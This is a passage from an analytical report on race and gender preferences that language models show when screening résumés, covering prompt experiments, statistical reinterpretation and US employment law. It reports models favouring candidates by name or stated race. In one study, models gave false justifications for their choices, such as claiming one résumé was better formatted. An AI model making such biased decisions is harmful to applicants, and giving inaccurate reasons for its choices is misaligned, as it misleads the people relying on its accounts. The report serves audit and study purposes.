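where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If the model accepts 95% of the White-named applications, its cut-off lies 1.645 standard deviations below their average. The Black-named applications average 0.2 standard deviations higher, so the cut-off is 1.845 below their average and 96.7% of them pass, a gap of 1.7 points. If the model accepts only 40% of the White-named applications, the same 0.2 advantage means that 47.9% of the Black-named ones pass. The gap is then 7.9 points, more than four times as large, although the strength of the preference is the same.

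To test whether the stricter acceptance rate could explain the whole effect of Meta's page, we can estimate each model's bonus from its results without company text, then apply that bonus at the stricter rate. The table compares the race gap this predicts with the actual gap. Gaps favour Black names unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Accepted, no company text | Accepted, Meta's page | Gap predicted from stricter screening | Actual gap |
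|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 3.4 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | 1.2 (White names) | 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Stricter screening explains only a small part of the gap in most models, with Gemma-2 27B the main exception. The predictions depend on small, imprecise gaps from the simple setting, but a moderate error in those gaps wouldn't change the conclusion. If Mistral's gap without company text had been 3.5 points instead of 1.9, the predicted gap would be about 6.5 points, still far below the observed 11.6.

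So Meta's page probably strengthened the preference itself. But the bonus is measured relative to the spread of the model's judgments, and a page full of general language about culture might instead have narrowed that spread by making applicants look more alike to the model. The same small advantage for a Black name would then change more decisions. Yes/no answers can't distinguish these explanations, but numerical scores for the same résumés might.

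Stricter screening better explains the effect of the top 10% demand on GPT-4o's race gap. With written reasoning, GPT-4o accepted about 80% of applications before the demand and 20% after it. Those rates are equally far from 50%, so a constant preference should produce about the same gap at both. The gap was almost 4 points before the demand and 4.6 points after it. GPT-4o's preference for Black names therefore seems to have persisted throughout, rather than disappearing when the model had to give reasons and returning when the job became competitive. Stricter screening doesn't explain the change in GPT-4o's preference for women, which doubled, or in Gemini's race gap, which was almost zero before the demand.

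This also matters for the results without Meta's diversity section. The chart shows the gaps for the shortened page but not the acceptance rates. If deleting the section made the models noticeably more lenient or stricter, two similar gaps could hide preferences of different strengths. Anyone who repeats the test should publish the acceptance rates too.

### Later tests of the same preference

The closest follow-up is by Arcuschin and colleagues, who used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and a job at Meta. They tested seven models that were released in 2025 and reasoned before answering. One language model looked at a few sample résumés and proposed traits that might influence a decision, from gender to fluency in Spanish. Another wrote two versions of each résumé, one with the trait and one without. The researchers tested each trait with McNemar's test, using a stricter threshold to account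 for the number of traits, and reported only preferences that the models rarely gave as a reason for their decisions.

They found a preference for women in five of the seven models and a preference for Black names in five. Most of these preferences were between 3 and 5 points. No model had a preference in the opposite direction that met their criteria. Claude Sonnet 4 (the model called Claude 4 Sonnet above) favoured women by as much as 5.1 points and Black names by as much as 3.7.

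These gaps are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with yes/no answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think written reasoning is the likely cause. But the models in their experiment still showed a preference when they reasoned, even without being told to accept only the top 10%, so reasoning seems to reduce the preference without reliably removing it.

In a separate check, they ran Gemma 3 12B on all 1,336 combinations of résumé and job description, rewriting the pairs from scratch three times. The gap in favour of Black candidates was between 2.0 and 2.3 points each time. Mentioning that a candidate was willing to relocate, a minor but legitimate detail, had about as much influence, raising acceptance by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Karvonen and Marks had found a race gap of 10.3 points for the same model when it answered only yes or no.

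Arcuschin and colleagues did not run the hiring test without company text, so its results can't show whether Meta's page mattered. Their university admissions test is more informative because its prompt contained no culture page or diversity statement. The prompt told the model to act as an experienced admissions officer at a highly selective institution and to consider the application carefully. Four models still favoured applicants from racial minorities, by 2.6 to 5.8 points, and three favoured women, by 2.6 to 6.0 points.

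This supports Karvonen and Marks's finding that a model can still show a preference of several points after Meta's diversity section is deleted from the prompt. Admissions may be a special case, because so much has been written about diversity at American universities that a model could draw on it unprompted. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote in some of its admissions decisions that an applicant "adds diversity value".

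In an earlier audit of 11 models, Gaebler and colleagues changed the description of the hiring school district from diverse to predominantly White, and the slight preference for women and racial minorities held, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the preference comes from training rather than from the wording of the prompt. That may be right for the small preference in that audit, but the jump from about 1 point to 9 in Claude 4 Sonnet shows that the prompt can matter a great deal. Changing a district's demographics is also only loosely comparable to removing a statement of values, because demographics are a fact about the employer rather than a goal it has set.

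Nobody seems to have repeated Karvonen and Marks's experiment of deleting the diversity section with models released in 2026. Gao and colleagues tested several such models, but without any text about company culture. They found a gap of only 0.37 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured Black names by 8.4 points when Karvonen and Marks gave it Meta's page. The résumés and jobs also differed, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the page. Still, an employer has little reason to assume that a model that looks neutral with a plain prompt will stay neutral when the prompt includes the company's careers page.

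## One sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion in the system prompt

Gerszberg and colleagues tested whether adding a single sentence to the prompt would make models treat men and women alike. The sentence asked the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. The work began with Gerszberg's 2024 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the models date from about then.

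The researchers used 120 résumés, five from each of 24 fields, in two experiments that tested gender but not race. In one experiment they put common male and female names on the résumés, such as Jacob and Emily. In the other they used gender-neutral names, such as Jordan and Casey, followed by pronouns for a man, a woman or a non-binary person. They asked the models separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. They asked each question with and without the diversity sentence, and with and without a request for reasons.

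Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man, and they tended to rate women as more qualified, but most of them offered women less money. The pay differences were small, averaging under 3 cents on the dollar across all fields. The largest among more than a thousand combinations of model, field and prompt came from Mistral, which offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men when the prompt contained the diversity sentence. Luck probably played a large part in that result, because it comes from only five résumés and is the most extreme of so many.

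In *On Bias in Large Language Models*, a poster about the experiment, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo conclude that neither the sentence nor the request for reasons is enough to "fully mitigate bias". This conclusion is cautious, because their detailed results suggest that the sentence increased the difference between men and women in several models.

### What the sentence did to hiring decisions

The researchers didn't publish a hiring gap for each model and prompt. They published *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender made no difference at all. In the experiment with male and female names, each p-value can be converted into the number of standard errors between the two hiring rates:

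*z* = |*w* − *m*| / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *w* and *m* are the hiring rates for women and men, *p* is the overall hiring rate and *n* is the number of answers per gender. A *z* above about 2 would be unusual if gender made no difference. The table shows the converted values. GPT-4 was tested only in the pronoun experiment.

| Model | Plain prompt | Diversity sentence | Request for reasons | Both |
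|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

(The researchers' list of versions gives the same identifier for Llama 2 70B as for Llama 2 13B. This is presumably a typing error, but the 70B results need some caution.)

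Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B showed a clear difference between men and women with the plain prompt, but five of the six models did with the diversity sentence. Each value in the table could easily be off by 1 or 2 by chance, so the changes in Mistral and Llama 2 13B may be noise. The changes in GPT-3.5 and the other two Llama models are too large to be noise.

The size of the gap in percentage points depends on the number of answers. If the researchers ran every résumé under all 25 names for each gender, they had 3,000 answers per gender. GPT-3.5's gap would then have grown from roughly 2 or 3 points to between 7 and 12, assuming it hired between 10% and 90% of the candidates. An effect of that size from the added text would be comparable to what Karvonen and Marks found when they added Meta's entire page.

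A change in strictness is unlikely to explain the increase in *z*. If a model's preference stays constant and its hiring rate moves from 95% to 50%, *z* grows by a factor of only about 1.7. In GPT-3.5, *z* grew almost fourfold.

The results for the other two questions are consistent with this. Across both experiments, adding the sentence strengthened the evidence of a difference between men and women in 12 of 13 comparisons of qualification ratings, and weakened it in 10 of 13 comparisons of salary offers. The researchers report that nearly all of their hiring and qualification results favoured women, while salaries favoured men. The simplest reading is that the sentence moved all three kinds of answer towards women, increasing an existing preference in hiring and qualification and reducing men's advantage in salary.

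GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, doesn't fit this pattern. Its hiring decisions in the pronoun experiment showed no clear difference between the groups, with or without the added sentence. The pronoun results are also harder to interpret because the hiring test seems to compare men, women and non-binary people all at once, so a strong result might come entirely from how a model treats non-binary candidates.

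### What a p-value leaves out

This takes some reconstruction because Gerszberg and colleagues built their measure of bias from p-values. Their poster describes the measure as the probability that two samples come from the same distribution, which is a common misreading of p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the two samples do come from the same distribution.

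A p-value also depends on both the size of a gap and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found 1,750 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man and 827 in which it accepted only the woman. McNemar's statistic for that split is about 330, which makes the p-value smaller than one in 10⁷⁰, but the gap is only 1.92 percentage points. With 500 pairs instead of 48,048, the same behaviour would have produced a split of about 18 to 9 and a statistic of 2.4, which isn't significant. An auditor who measured bias by p-value would call the same model extremely biased in the larger audit and nearly unbiased in the smaller one.

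The tests that Gerszberg and colleagues used don't show which gender a model favours. A prompt that turned a 3-point preference for men into a 3-point preference for women would barely change their measure. This matters most for GPT-3.5, because other researchers disagree about which gender it favours. Gerszberg and colleagues' results make it likely that GPT-3.5's larger gap favoured women, but the p-values alone would look the same if it had favoured men.

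The salary comparison used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions. Suppose a model offers men and women the same average salary but gives men more of the very high and very low offers. With enough data, the test will detect this difference, and the measure will count it as bias.

They then scored each remedy by how often it produced less bias than the plain prompt. A remedy with no effect would score about 50%, because random variation is as likely to lower the measured bias as to raise it.

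Better measures are easy to compute. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, use the natural logarithm of the ratio between two groups' hiring rates. On this scale, the 13% advantage for women in post-trained models is +0.119 (the logarithm of 1.13), and the plus sign means the models favoured women. They can compare this with experiments on human employers, where the average advantage for women was about 4%. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports effect sizes where a positive number means a preference for women.

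### A value and an order in the same sentence

Even if the sentence did increase the preference for women, it isn't clear that the words "diversity, equity, and inclusion" were responsible, because the same sentence tells the model to be fair and unbiased. The mention of diversity might lead a model to favour women, or the instruction to be fair might lead it to overcorrect for discrimination. Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that models overcompensate when they detect a risk of giving a biased answer. They didn't test the two parts of the sentence separately, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

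There is a little evidence on the second part alone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), an earlier report on the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, describes a test in which they told GPT-3.5 to follow the anti-discrimination guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The model still gave somewhat higher scores to women and racial minorities, as it had without the instruction. This makes it more likely that the diversity wording caused the jump in the table. But the test used different applications and a different form of answer, and a reminder about legal guidelines isn't the same as a request to be fair.

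One sentence may do more than the whole diversity section of Meta's page because it tells the model to uphold a value, while Meta's text describes the company. Removing Meta's section seemed to make little difference in Karvonen and Marks's test. An operator who writes "our company values diversity" may then get a different result from one who writes "uphold our value of diversity". This is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two wordings and the two studies used different models. Gerszberg and colleagues used Llama 2, the first Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from January 2024, all older than the models in the deletion test.

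### Asking for reasons

Asking for reasons had a large effect by itself, mostly on how many people the models hired. Without the diversity sentence, it reduced hiring by 15% in the experiment with male and female names and by 26% in the one with pronouns. With the sentence in the prompt, the reductions were 40% and 34%, respectively. An employer who adds both the sentence and the request to a prompt could reject many applicants it would otherwise have hired, whether or not the gap changes.

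The effect on the gap varied by model. Adding the request to the diversity sentence lowered *z* from 8.2 to 2.1 in Llama 2 13B but raised it from 6.4 to 11.6 in Llama 2 7B. Newer models seem just as inconsistent. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking 18 models for a rationale reduced bias in some and increased it in others, with no clear overall change.

### Newer tests of short prompts

Nobody seems to have repeated the one-sentence experiment with models released in 2025 or 2026. In a later study, Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi gave models a short text with a much stronger point of view. They used 332,044 real job advertisements and asked mid-sized open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. When the prompt told the model to answer as an advocate of women's rights, women received more than 95% of the callbacks,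 according to The Register (2025).

A prompt can produce an extreme preference for women without telling the model to prefer them. But few employers would write such a prompt, and a persona brings in everything the model associates with that kind of person. Forcing a choice between equal candidates also exaggerates the result. A company value in a yes/no screening prompt would probably have a much smaller effect.

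## Inclusive and exclusionary job advertisements compared

Employers that don't include a statement of values in their prompts usually still include the job advertisement, and many advertisements briefly mention diversity. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested whether such wording changes how models treat candidates of different races. When the advertisement welcomed minority candidates, the models scored Black candidates 1.29 points higher than White candidates on a ten-point scale. When it stressed cultural fit, the difference was 0.09 points.

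This evidence that diversity text can create a preference is weaker than it looks. The models were recommending jobs to people, not deciding whom to interview, and the experiment had no neutral advertisement for comparison.

### A job title, a race and a few sentences

The six open-weight models were Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. They are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and can all run on an ordinary computer.

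Kitahara and Yamaguchi drafted the 20 pairs of advertisements with another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and edited them by hand. In the inclusive version for a software engineer, the employer seeks a diverse team, uses structured rubrics to reduce bias and offers mentoring to early-career applicants from underrepresented groups. In the exclusionary version, the employer wants someone who will fit into a "tight-knit engineering culture" and match the polished style its long-standing clients expect. Some of the exclusionary advertisements are less subtle. In the one for a sales representative, the employer wants people whom existing customers recognise as "one of us" and who are comfortable networking over golf and dinner.

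The system message contained the advertisement and gave the model the role of a recruitment agent. A second message included only the candidate's race or ethnicity and the fact that the candidate was exploring new opportunities. The model then rated how strongly it would recommend the job to that candidate on a scale from 1 to 10.

Each average in the table comes from 120 ratings, one for each advertisement and model.

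| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | Exclusionary advertisement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

The gap in favour of Black candidates is 1.29 points (8.45 − 7.16) with inclusive wording and 0.09 points (6.25 − 6.16) with exclusionary wording. The change of wording therefore changed this gap by 1.20 points, the gap between Hispanic and White candidates by 0.97 points, and the gap between Asian and White candidates by 0.57 points.

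Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the exclusionary wording as penalising non-White candidates. These candidates' scores did fall further than White candidates' scores, but they started higher, and White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advertisement. On average, the cultural-fit language removed most of Black candidates' advantage over White candidates but did not put them behind.

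The researchers tested each group's drop separately but did not test the difference between the drops. Their published effect sizes allow a rough estimate. If each model's scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 1.20-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

By the same calculation, scores within a single model have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the gap under inclusive wording is larger than one standard deviation. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave White names a bonus of about 0.13 standard deviations. A gap roughly ten times that size suggests that the models were doing something other than screening résumés.

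### Gemma and Mistral at opposite ends

The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With inclusive advertisements, most models favoured non-White candidates, and Gemma 3 did so by up to 2.03 points. With exclusionary advertisements, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

Mistral considerably lowered the average for exclusionary advertisements, which was 0.29 points in favour of the three non-White groups over White candidates. If Mistral's figure also covers all three groups, the other five models must have averaged about 0.6 points in favour of non-White candidates. In those five models as a group, wording about cultural fit seems to have roughly halved the preference.

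Kitahara and Yamaguchi don't report each model's gap under both kinds of advertisement, so it's unclear whether Gemma 3 responded strongly to the inclusive wording or favours non-White candidates whatever the advertisement contains.

The researchers subtracted each model's average score from its ratings to check whether the gap came from some models giving higher scores than others. The gap stayed at 1.29 points, but this check could not have changed it. Every model rated every group the same number of times, so the subtraction lowered each group's average by the same amount.

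Models from the same two developers were also at opposite ends of the range in a study of gender. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found that Google's Gemma 2 chose the woman over an equally qualified man for 87.3% of Indian job advertisements, while Mistral AI's Ministral chose her for 1.4%. But Karvonen and Marks found the largest preference for Black names in a Mistral model, so the developer is evidently a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

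### Competitive and cooperative wording

Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran a similar experiment on gender, with 40 advertisements that don't mention diversity. Half use competitive language, such as "dominant" and "decisive", and half use cooperative language, such as "supportive" and "considerate". Psychologists have found that women feel they would belong less in a job advertised with competitive wording.

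Women averaged 6.72 with competitive advertisements and 7.53 with cooperative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. The gap went from 0.13 points in favour of men to 0.42 in favour of women, a change of about 0.55 points. By the same rough calculation as before, the change has a margin of error of about 0.35 points.

The two sets of advertisements differed in their jobs as well as their wording. The competitive set includes a regional director and a corporate counsel, while the cooperative set includes a receptionist and an early childhood assistant. When the researchers removed the titles and kept the descriptions, women's scores still differed by 0.69 points and men's by 0.28. The titles alone had no clear effect. Even without a title, though, many descriptions reveal the occupation, for example by mentioning the supervision of young children.

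Real advertisements show the same association on a much larger scale. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that individual words in an advertisement could explain nearly half of the variation in how likely Llama 3.1 was to choose the woman. The model chose women more often when advertisements used words about empathy and motivation, and men more often when they used words about aggression and supervision. Wording varies with occupation in real advertisements, so these results can't show which of the two the model responded to.

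About 2% of the Indian advertisements stated a preference for a man or a woman, and the models mostly followed it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes another study, by Sivakaminathan and Musi, in which ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates reproduced the gendered emphasis of job descriptions. Wording unrelated to diversity can therefore also influence a model. An employer who removed every reference to inclusion but kept "dominant" and "headstrong" might still change the gap.

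### Which advertisement moved the gap?

Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared inclusive wording with wording chosen for its association with exclusion, rather than with a neutral baseline. Their 1.20-point difference is between two loaded versions, and a neutral advertisement could fall anywhere between them or outside that range.

The published scores are equally compatible with two explanations. If a plain list of duties would have produced a gap of 1.29 points in favour of Black candidates, the inclusive wording had no effect and the language of cultural fit removed an existing preference. If the plain list would have produced a gap of 0.09 points, the inclusive wording created nearly the whole preference.

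Other research makes an existing preference quite plausible. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2 70 kinds of yes/no question, such as whether to make a job offer or grant a visa. When the prompt stated a person's race and had no added text about discrimination, the model gave more favourable answers for non-White people.

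*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports a similar result for job advertisements. GPT-4o rated how well the same advertisement matched different search queries, ten times per query. It labelled an advertisement for engineering jobs "bad" 8 times when the query mentioned White people and 5 times when it mentioned Black people. For jobs waiting tables, the counts were 8 and 2. The researchers selected these examples because the differences were large, so the examples are weak evidence of the average difference. GPT-4o may also have rated the advertisements lower because a search for jobs for White people looks discriminatory.

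In a second part of their experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had the models play a job seeker of a stated race and rate each job by how much it interested them in that role. They also ran this part without specifying a race.

| Job seeker | Inclusive advertisement | Exclusionary advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Race unspecified | 8.18 | 7.45 |
| White | 8.11 | 7.42 |
| Black | 8.48 | 6.88 |
| Hispanic | 8.52 | 7.27 |
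| Asian | 8.43 | 7.35 |

Stating that the job seeker was White made almost no difference. Stating that the job seeker was Black raised interest by 0.30 points with inclusive advertisements and lowered it by 0.57 with exclusionary ones. The exclusionary wording thus accounted for about two-thirds of the additional drop for Black job seekers.

If the recruiter scores followed the same pattern as the job-seeker scores, most of the 1.20-point change would come from the cultural-fit language rather than the diversity text. But the patterns may differ, because with exclusionary advertisements Black candidates still scored slightly higher than White candidates in the recruiter role, whereas they scored more than half a point lower in the job-seeker role.

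The inclusive advertisements also vary. About a third of them welcome particular groups by name, such as "candidates of color" or immigrants. Several others only promise equal treatment. The advertisement for an elementary school aide states that race, ethnicity and national origin "are not considered", and the one for an accountant emphasises technical qualifications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi averaged over both kinds, although an invitation to one group and a promise to ignore race might well have different effects, as might the two halves of Gerszberg and colleagues' diversity sentence.

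Most of the advertisements in both versions contain little about the job itself, and nearly every sentence concerns inclusion or cultural fit. Such language makes up far more of the text than it would in a normal advertisement with an equal-opportunity line at the bottom. This may help explain why the wording appears to have such a strong effect here, while Karvonen and Marks saw no clear change after deleting the diversity section from Meta's much longer page. The equal-opportunity statements that An and colleagues tested in real postings didn't change the overall pattern either.

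### Race in plain sight and no résumé

Employers rarely state an applicant's race outright in a screening prompt, but in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's prompt, race was almost the only difference between candidates.

Two studies suggest how much this could have inflated the scores. When Tamkin and colleagues repeated their test with names instead of stated races, the preference for non-White people became much smaller, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

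Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. The models generally declined less often when a résumé signalled race or gender explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association for a particular group, than when only the name did. With explicit signals, they chose White men over an equal competitor in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. Their written justifications were sometimes false, such as claiming that one résumé was better formatted when the two were similar.

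A résumé would also have given the models other information to use. A model given only a job title and a race can base its score on little besides the race, the wording or a default number. Some of the inclusive advertisements value language skills or experience of several cultures, which a model might infer from a candidate's ethnicity. That inference can't explain most of the result, however, because Black candidates scored higher than Hispanic and Asian ones.

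There is some evidence that résumé content makes little difference to bias. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) tested ten models for gender bias and found that it didn't vary with résumé content in eight of them. But every model was given a résumé, so the finding doesn't cover candidates with no qualifications listed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi think that their minimal profiles and stated races probably made the effects they found larger than they would be with full résumés.

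### Recommending a job and screening an applicant

Kitahara and Yamaguchi's prompt asked for a recommendation, which involves comparing different jobs for one person. They say future work should examine whether wording has the same effect in screening, where a model compares different people for one job.

A candidate's background can be a fair reason to give a different recommendation. If an employer offers mentoring to early-career applicants from underrepresented groups, only some candidates can use that benefit. A human careers adviser could therefore recommend the job more warmly to a Black graduate without thinking any less of a White one. The adviser might also warn a Black candidate about an employer that wants staff who look and sound like its oldest customers. Neither judgment means the adviser would choose the Black candidate if both applied.

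The job-seeker ratings partly support this interpretation. No employer chooses a candidate in that task, so the ratings can reflect only how appealing a job seems for a person of a given race. Changing the wording still moved the gap between Black and White job seekers by about 0.9 points, three-quarters as much as in the recruiter role. Much of the change in the recruiter scores could therefore come from the models' estimates of where a candidate would feel welcome.

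Those estimates explain the size of the preference less well. Whichever advertisement the models were given, the gap was 0.6 to 0.9 points more favourable to Black candidates in the recruiter role than in the job-seeker role. The recruiter role seems to have brought out an additional preference under both kinds of wording. This comparison is only suggestive, since the models may use the ten-point scale differently in the two tasks.

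The consequences of a gap also depend on how the scores are used. Suppose a job board rates two openings for each user, one with an inclusive advertisement and one with an exclusionary one, and shows the higher-rated opening first. Using the average scores, the inclusive and exclusionary jobs would be rated 7.16 and 6.16 for a White user, and 8.45 and 6.25 for a Black user. Both users would see the inclusive job first, even though its ratings for the two users differ by 1.29 points.

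If the board instead shows only jobs rated 8 or above, the Black user sees the inclusive job and the White user sees neither job. If an employer uses the same scores to rank candidates, the 1.29 points become a large advantage for the Black candidate. The employer would then be judging candidates' suitability by scores that rate how well the job suits them.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi chose job recommendation as their task because, they say, it is the dominant commercial use of language models in hiring. The two works they cite for this date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. If the claim is right, the experiment is relevant to job boards and staffing agencies, but an employer deciding whom to interview still can't use a gap in recommendation scores to estimate the gap in its own interview rates.

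### What "prosocial overcorrection" means

Kitahara and Yamaguchi use the term "prosocial overcorrection" for the higher scores that non-White candidates received with inclusive advertisements. They say the label is "descriptive rather than normative", because researchers disagree about whether favouring historically marginalised groups is a bias or a way of correcting one. They still treat any departure from "merit-neutral" evaluation as a legitimate audit finding, whichever group it favours, and propose a four-step audit procedure.

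Calling a preference an overcorrection suggests that the models once had a bias against non-White candidates, that somebody tried to remove it, and that the attempt went too far. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested only finished models, so their experiment can't show whether any of this happened. Castleman and colleagues also suggest over-correction as an explanation for their results, but they too tested only finished models.

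Kitahara and Yamaguchi consider their result consistent with the over-correction that An and colleagues reported in models such as GPT-4o, but the two patterns don't match very well. An and colleagues report in VoxDev that those models disadvantaged Black men, whom a general correction in favour of Black candidates should have helped. When Kitahara and Yamaguchi combined race and gender in their job-seeker task, they found no sign that the effect of race differed between men and women.

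They suggest that the difference arose because their advertisements contained many racial cues and none about gender. If so, their experiment measured how models respond to unusually strong racial cues, which is different from the preference An and colleagues found in ordinary hiring prompts.

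## What US employment law says about a preference nobody ordered

Suppose an employer pastes a statement into its screening prompt saying that it values diversity and welcomes applicants from all backgrounds. The statement is lawful and doesn't tell the model to prefer anyone. An auditor then runs 1,000 paired tests, and the model accepts 37% of the Black-named applications and 30% of the identical White-named ones. (The numbers are invented, but a gap of 7 percentage points in favour of Black names is close to what Karvonen and Marks found in GPT-4o with Meta's page in the prompt.)

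Suppose the discordant pairs split 90 to 20 in favor of the Black name. The model rejected 700 White-named applications, and 90 of them (about 13%) would have led to an interview under the Black name. Has the employer broken the law, and could one of those 90 applicants prove it?

The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers with 15 or more workers. The statute, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, bars an employer from refusing to hire or otherwise discriminating against any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". White applicants have the same protection as Black ones, as the Supreme Court held in McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation (1976). Being denied an interview can be enough for a claim. *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work* (2025), from the Equal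 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute against private employers, lists interview selection among the decisions Title VII covers.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A rejected applicant could bring two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, and it requires proof of intent. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that selects one group at a markedly lower rate without adequate job-related justification, whether or not the employer intended it. The Supreme Court established this second rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company's education and test requirements kept Black workers out of its better-paid departments and had no proven connection to job performance. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991.

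Disparate impact seems the natural claim, since nobody at the company ordered the preference. The applicants would have to identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. The employer would then have to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, which seems hard to do for a preference based on names. Even if the employer succeeded, the applicants could still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Deleting the diversity statement would qualify only if it reduced the gap, and Karvonen and Marks's deletion test suggests that it might not.

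But a paired test doesn't measure disparate impact, because it compares otherwise identical applications, while disparate impact depends on the rates at which real groups of applicants succeed. Suppose the White applicants to this employer have more relevant experience, enough to raise their interview rate to 37% as well. The two groups' rates are then equal, so there is no disparate impact, even though the model still rejects some White applicants because of their names. Those applicants would need to claim disparate treatment.

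The employer couldn't defend against such a claim by showing equal totals. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), Black employees failed a written test at a higher rate than White employees, and the employer then promoted enough Black employees to balance the final numbers. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals.

### The paired test as proof of causation

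In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), which extended Title VII to gay and transgender workers, the Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. This is a thought experiment when a human manager made the decision, but when a language model made it, an applicant's lawyers can carry out the test by running the rejected application again under another name.

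Rerunning the application under different names would require the exact prompt, the same version of the model, and probably several names, since a single name might change a borderline answer for reasons unrelated to race. If the application failed under every White name and passed under most Black ones, that would be stronger evidence of causation than almost anything available against a human employer.

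Title VII also has an easier standard, which Congress added in 1991. A plaintiff has to show only that race was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even though other factors also motivated it. This could help some of the 610 White applicants in the example whom the model would have rejected under either name, because if the model also gives scores, the name may have lowered their scores without changing the outcome.

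But winning on that basis brings less if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. The court can then declare a violation, order some changes and award legal fees, but it can't award damages or a job. The 90 applicants whose names changed the answer are in a much stronger position, and so are the 20 Black applicants whom the model would have interviewed under a White name. An overall gap in favour of their group doesn't cancel their claims.

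### Whose intent was it?

Causation is the easier half of a disparate treatment claim. An applicant would also have to get from the model's behaviour to the employer's intent, with an argument like this:

1. The model rejected the applicant because of a name that signalled race.
2. The employer gave the model the job of screening, so the model's decision is the employer's decision.
3. An employer that rejects somebody because of race discriminates intentionally, even if no person at the company wanted that result.

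The paired test can show that the name changed the answer, and the employer will struggle to deny responsibility for a screening process it chose and set up. It may have more success if a recruiter read each application and made the final decision. Even then, Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), decided under a different employment statute, shows that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone, although the supervisors in that case had motives of their own.

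The third step is the decisive one, and the precedents support both sides. In Teamsters v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court called proof of discriminatory motive critical to a disparate treatment claim, but allowed courts to infer motive in some cases from the difference in treatment itself. An employer would argue there was no motive to infer, because no human considered the applicant's race and a model has no motives in the legal sense.

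The applicant could answer with Thomas v. Eastman Kodak (1999), in which a federal appeals court held that Title VII covers evaluations shaped by unthinking stereotypes as well as conscious ones. A manager who marks down a Black employee without realising why has still treated her differently because of race. The applicant could also cite UAW v. Johnson Controls (1991). A battery manufacturer had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, and the Supreme Court held that its good intentions did not make an explicitly sex-based policy neutral.

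Neither case settles whether a preference that a model learned in training can count as the employer's own intent. The Kodak employee's evaluations came from a human supervisor, and Johnson Controls had written its policy down. No appeals court appears to have decided the question for software.

### After the audit

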